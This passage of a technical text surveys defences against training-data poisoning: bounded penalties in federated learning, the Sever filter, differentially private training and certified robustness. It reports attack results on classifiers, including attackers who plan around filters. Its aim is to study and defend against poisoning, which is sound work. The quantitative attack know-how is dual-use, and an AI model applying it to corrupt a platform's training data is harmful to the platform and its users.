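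They also suggest that long gradients are a common sign of poisoning, but an honest minority of the same size as the poisoned group would have them too. At the 28.6% share, the poisoned points' average gradient was about 2.5 times as long as the clean points' under both attacks. By the cancellation equation, any group with that share of the data has an average gradient 71.4/28.6 = 2.5 times as long as everyone else's at a minimum of the loss, unless both are zero.

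### How hard one user can pull

In personalised federated learning, the squared penalty λ‖ρ − θ_n‖² between the shared model ρ and a user's local model θ_n does not limit the user's influence on the shared model, so the counter-gradient attack can reach any target. Farhadkhani and colleagues replaced it with the unsquared penalty λ‖ρ − θ_n‖. The gradient of this penalty has length λ whenever the two models differ, so the server can ignore any reported gradient longer than λ.

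If every user supplies enough data to keep their local model where they want it, the squared penalty makes the shared model the average of the users' preferred models. The unsquared penalty makes it their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. When each model is a single number, this is the ordinary median.

Suppose ten honest users prefer the values −9, −7, −5 and so on up to 9. An eleventh user who claims to prefer 1,000 moves the average from 0 to about 91, but moves the median only from 0 to 1. If the ten honest users all preferred 0, the median would not move at all. With the unsquared penalty, a single user can hold the shared model at a target only if the sum of the honest users' pulls there has length at most λ. That can happen where honest users disagree and their pulls nearly cancel.

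In the MNIST test, the unsquared penalty stopped the counter-gradient attack. The evidence for this defence is experimental, because Farhadkhani and colleagues found the attack much harder to analyse with the unsquared penalty. They prove, for a smoothed version of the penalty, that if the attack converges, it either reaches the target or ends with the attacker reporting a pull of full length directly towards the target.

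They call the second outcome partially honest because the attacker's report points toward where the attacker wants the model to go. This outcome also shows that the counter-gradient attack is not the best one against this penalty. According to earlier work they cite, users can gain slightly by misreporting to a geometric median. An attacker who knows about the penalty might therefore do somewhat better than the one in the test, but still could not pull harder than λ.

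The limit applies to each account, so it protects the shared model only if one person cannot open many accounts. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. They argue that safe learning requires data cryptographically signed by a known source.

The geometric median can also leave some honest users with no influence over the shared model. If seven users prefer 0 and three prefer 10, the average is 3 but the median is 0. The three still get a personalised service from their own local models, but they would not on a platform with a single model for everyone.

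### Which points stay in the training set

Lu, Kamath and Yu tested a filter called Sever against gradient cancelling. Sever computes the gradient at each training point, finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, and removes the points whose gradients are furthest from the average in that direction.

The cancellation equation suggests why this can work. If the agent controls 2.9% of the data, its average gradient must be about 33 times as long as the clean data's, but if it controls half, the two only need to be the same length. An agent with a larger share therefore doesn't need such unusual points. In Lu and colleagues' experiment on least-squares regression, the poisoned points moved closer to the clean data as the agent's share grew.

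The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a logistic regression model for MNIST lost under gradient cancelling.

| Controlled share | Any pixel values, no filter | Any pixel values, Sever | Pixels in clean range, no filter | Pixels in clean range, Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| 9.1% | 63.83 | 59.79 | 26.77 | 25.53 |
| 50% | 67.01 | 65.01 | 28.99 | 27.89 |

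(Lu and colleagues give the first figure as 22.97 in their main comparison.) Sever recovered about 10 points at the smallest share but only 2 when the agent controlled half the data. It recovered less than 2 points at any share when the poisoned images stayed within the clean range. At a 9.1% share, simply limiting the pixel range recovered about 37 points, compared with 4 for Sever.

The results for neural networks were similar. When the attacker controlled 2.9% of the training data, Sever reduced the loss from 6.10 to 3.22 points for a fully connected network and from 9.55 to 5.55 for a convolutional one. Lu and colleagues also found that, for logistic regression at a 9.1% share, deleting training examples with high influence scores recovered only 0.32 points, and training on the worst of several randomly altered copies of each image recovered only 0.18.

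The test favoured Sever in two ways. Sever deleted as many points as the attacker had added, a number a real platform would not know. If the platform guesses too high, it deletes honest data, and if nobody is attacking, every point it deletes is honest. The attacker, using gradient cancelling, also made no attempt to avoid detection.

Filters do much worse against an attacker who plans for them. Koh and colleagues tested five common filters, which flagged points that were far from others with the same label, for example, or that the model fitted badly. The filters stopped every existing attack in the tests. But attackers who planned for the filters raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% with a 2.9% share of the training data, and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. Filters are generally vulnerable because their standard for what is normal is based partly on data that the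 attacker supplied.

Honest data are most at risk of deletion when they come from people who differ from the majority, such as a group that finds a word offensive when most people do not.

### How much noise the learner adds

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. The learner adds random noise, so the same dataset can produce many different models. A training method is differentially private with budget κ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

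Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^κ · Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ.

A smaller κ means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Most papers write ε instead of κ, but here ε is the ratio of added to clean data.

This definition also limits what an agent can achieve. If δ is zero and the agent replaces k records, the probability that the trained model lands near the agent's target grows by a factor of at most e^(kκ). Suppose κ is 1 and training on clean data would land near the target once in a million runs. With five replaced records, the probability is at most about 0.015%, and with ten it is at most 2.2%. With 14, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the agent. The guarantee holds even if the agent knows everything about the method, but it is useful only when the agent replaces a handful of records, however large the dataset.

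The usual way to train a neural network privately is a variant of stochastic gradient descent. At each step, the learner clips the gradient of each point in the batch to length at most C and sums the clipped gradients. It then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum, divides by the batch size and takes a step. This method needs a δ above zero, which further weakens the guarantee for groups.

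*Crowding Out The Noise* studies a collective that uses gradient control against this learner. If the clipped gradients still allow the strategy along the whole path from θ0 to θ*, then after T steps, with probability at least 1 − p,

‖θ_T − θ*‖ ≤ (1 − ηB)^T ‖θ0 − θ*‖ + (σC/m) · K · (√d + √(2 log(1/p))).

Here η is the step size, m is the smallest batch size and d is the number of parameters. B is the controlled share times the strength of the pull towards the target after clipping, and K = (1 − (1 − ηB)^T)/B. The first term, the old result for gradient control, shrinks as training continues. The second accounts for the noise and does not go away. A larger controlled share reduces both terms, while more noise increases the second.

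Raising the clipping threshold C has opposite effects on the bound, because it allows the collective a stronger pull but also increases the noise, which is proportional to C.

The theorem guarantees only that the collective can get within a certain distance of its target, so the platform cannot take a large bound as proof that the collective will fail. The bound can also be very loose. With η = 0.1, B = 0.1, σ = C = 1, batches of 500 and 100 parameters, the noise term approaches 0.27 for p = 0.001. The proof adds up the noise as if it pushed in the same direction at every step, but independent noise partly cancels. For a constant pull, a direct calculation gives about 0.02 at the same confidence. With a million parameters, the theorem's noise term grows to about 20.

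The noise also has no preferred direction, so most of the systematic protection comes from clipping. The noise scatters the results around the point where the clipped gradients balance, whether that point is the agent's target or the model that clean data would produce.

The experiments measured how often a classifier gave the desired label to inputs with a planted signal. They did not test the distance bound, because the researchers consider it infeasible to identify a unique target model for a large network. The experiments used résumés, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and bank marketing records, with privacy budgets from 15 down to 1. On all four datasets, stronger privacy increased the share of the training data that the collective needed to succeed almost every time.

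That protection lowered accuracy most on the photographs. With the threshold C set to the median gradient length, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 86% without privacy to 61% with a budget of 15 and 44% with a budget of 1. Setting C to the lower quartile instead reduced the noise and raised the accuracy at those budgets to 73% and 57%. On the digits, accuracy fell only from about 100% to between 95% and 97% at the median threshold, and on the bank records it hardly changed.

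Hong and colleagues found similar drawbacks when they used the method against attacks on single test inputs. With a logistic regression model trained on shopping records, an attacker who could add several points succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping threshold. Tighter clipping increased the average number of points needed from 1.08 to 5.43. Clipping limited each point's influence, but the effects of several points in the same batch could still add up. Adding enough noise reduced the success rate to about 7% but also reduced the model's accuracy by 75%.

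*Crowding Out The Noise* cites earlier findings that private training can lower accuracy more for smaller groups, whose data the model needs to learn patterns that the majority does not share. The researchers also warn that a platform could use privacy as a pretext for weakening collectives, though they found no specific evidence of this. However, people may be more willing to join a collective if they believe that privacy hides their participation.

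### Proving a limit on the shift

The tests so far show what happened under particular attacks. A certificate bounds the result for every attack that a given set of rules allows, including those by an agent who knows the defence.

By the reasoning behind the sensitivity bound, a learner can calculate a simple certificate for strongly convex losses without knowing which points are clean. If no permitted point has a gradient longer than G at the trained model θ̂, the clean model is at most

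αG / ((1 − α)μ)

from the trained one, where μ is the strong convexity constant of the clean loss.

In the earlier example of logistic regression, with inputs of length at most 1 and μ = 0.01, the clean model's weights are within 2.02 of the trained model's if the agent controls no more than 1% of the data. The two models' scores on any input then differ by at most 2.02, so no poisoning could have changed a label that the trained model gives a probability above 88.3%. For a 10% share the bound is 22, which is too large to be useful because the penalty already keeps this model's weights below about 5.3 in length.

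A stronger regularisation penalty makes the bound smaller but does not always make the classifier more robust. The penalty also shrinks the model's scores, so a smaller shift can change a label. Koh and colleagues warn that more regularisation can make a learner more susceptible, because the learner is then less able to fit a small group of poisoned points.

Steinhardt and colleagues published an early certified defence in 2017, for learners that remove outliers before training. (The optimised attack that Hong and colleagues used comes from the same work.)

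Other methods certify an ensemble's predictions. The learner divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and predicts the label with the most votes. If each point's part does not depend on the other points, adding k points can change at most k votes and reduce the winning label's lead by at most 2k. This guarantee holds for any kind of model and any poisoned points, but each model is trained on little data. With 50 points per model, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed only if the number of points the agent adds is less than half the number of models, which is about 1% of the data. Larger parts would make the individual models more accurate but lower that limit. A minority group's examples may also be spread too thinly for any one model to learn from them.

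For ordinary gradient training, some methods calculate a range that must contain the parameters after each step, whatever the attacker did. These methods are sound, meaning that every guarantee they give is true. But they are incomplete, meaning that they can fail to recognise a robust model, because the ranges can grow too wide to guarantee anything.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* achieves both for very small models. It writes the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. A yes-or-no variable for each training point records whether the attacker changed it, and a constraint limits the number of changes. Other variables track the model's parameters at each step and the label of each test point.

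The solver searches for the most harmful attack while lowering an upper limit on the harm that any attack could do. When the harm from the worst attack it has found equals this limit, it has proved that no attack is worse. If it runs out of time first, the limit is still a valid certificate, though it may overstate the possible harm.

The researchers tested this on models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training points. On a synthetic dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only if the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. The earlier, incomplete methods did worse in all of these experiments and could not guarantee that the model would classify even one test point correctly.

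Calculating an exact certificate does not change the training, so it does not reduce accuracy or remove anyone's data. But the certificate applies only to one set of starting parameters and one order of the training points. Retraining the model with a different random seed would require a new certificate.
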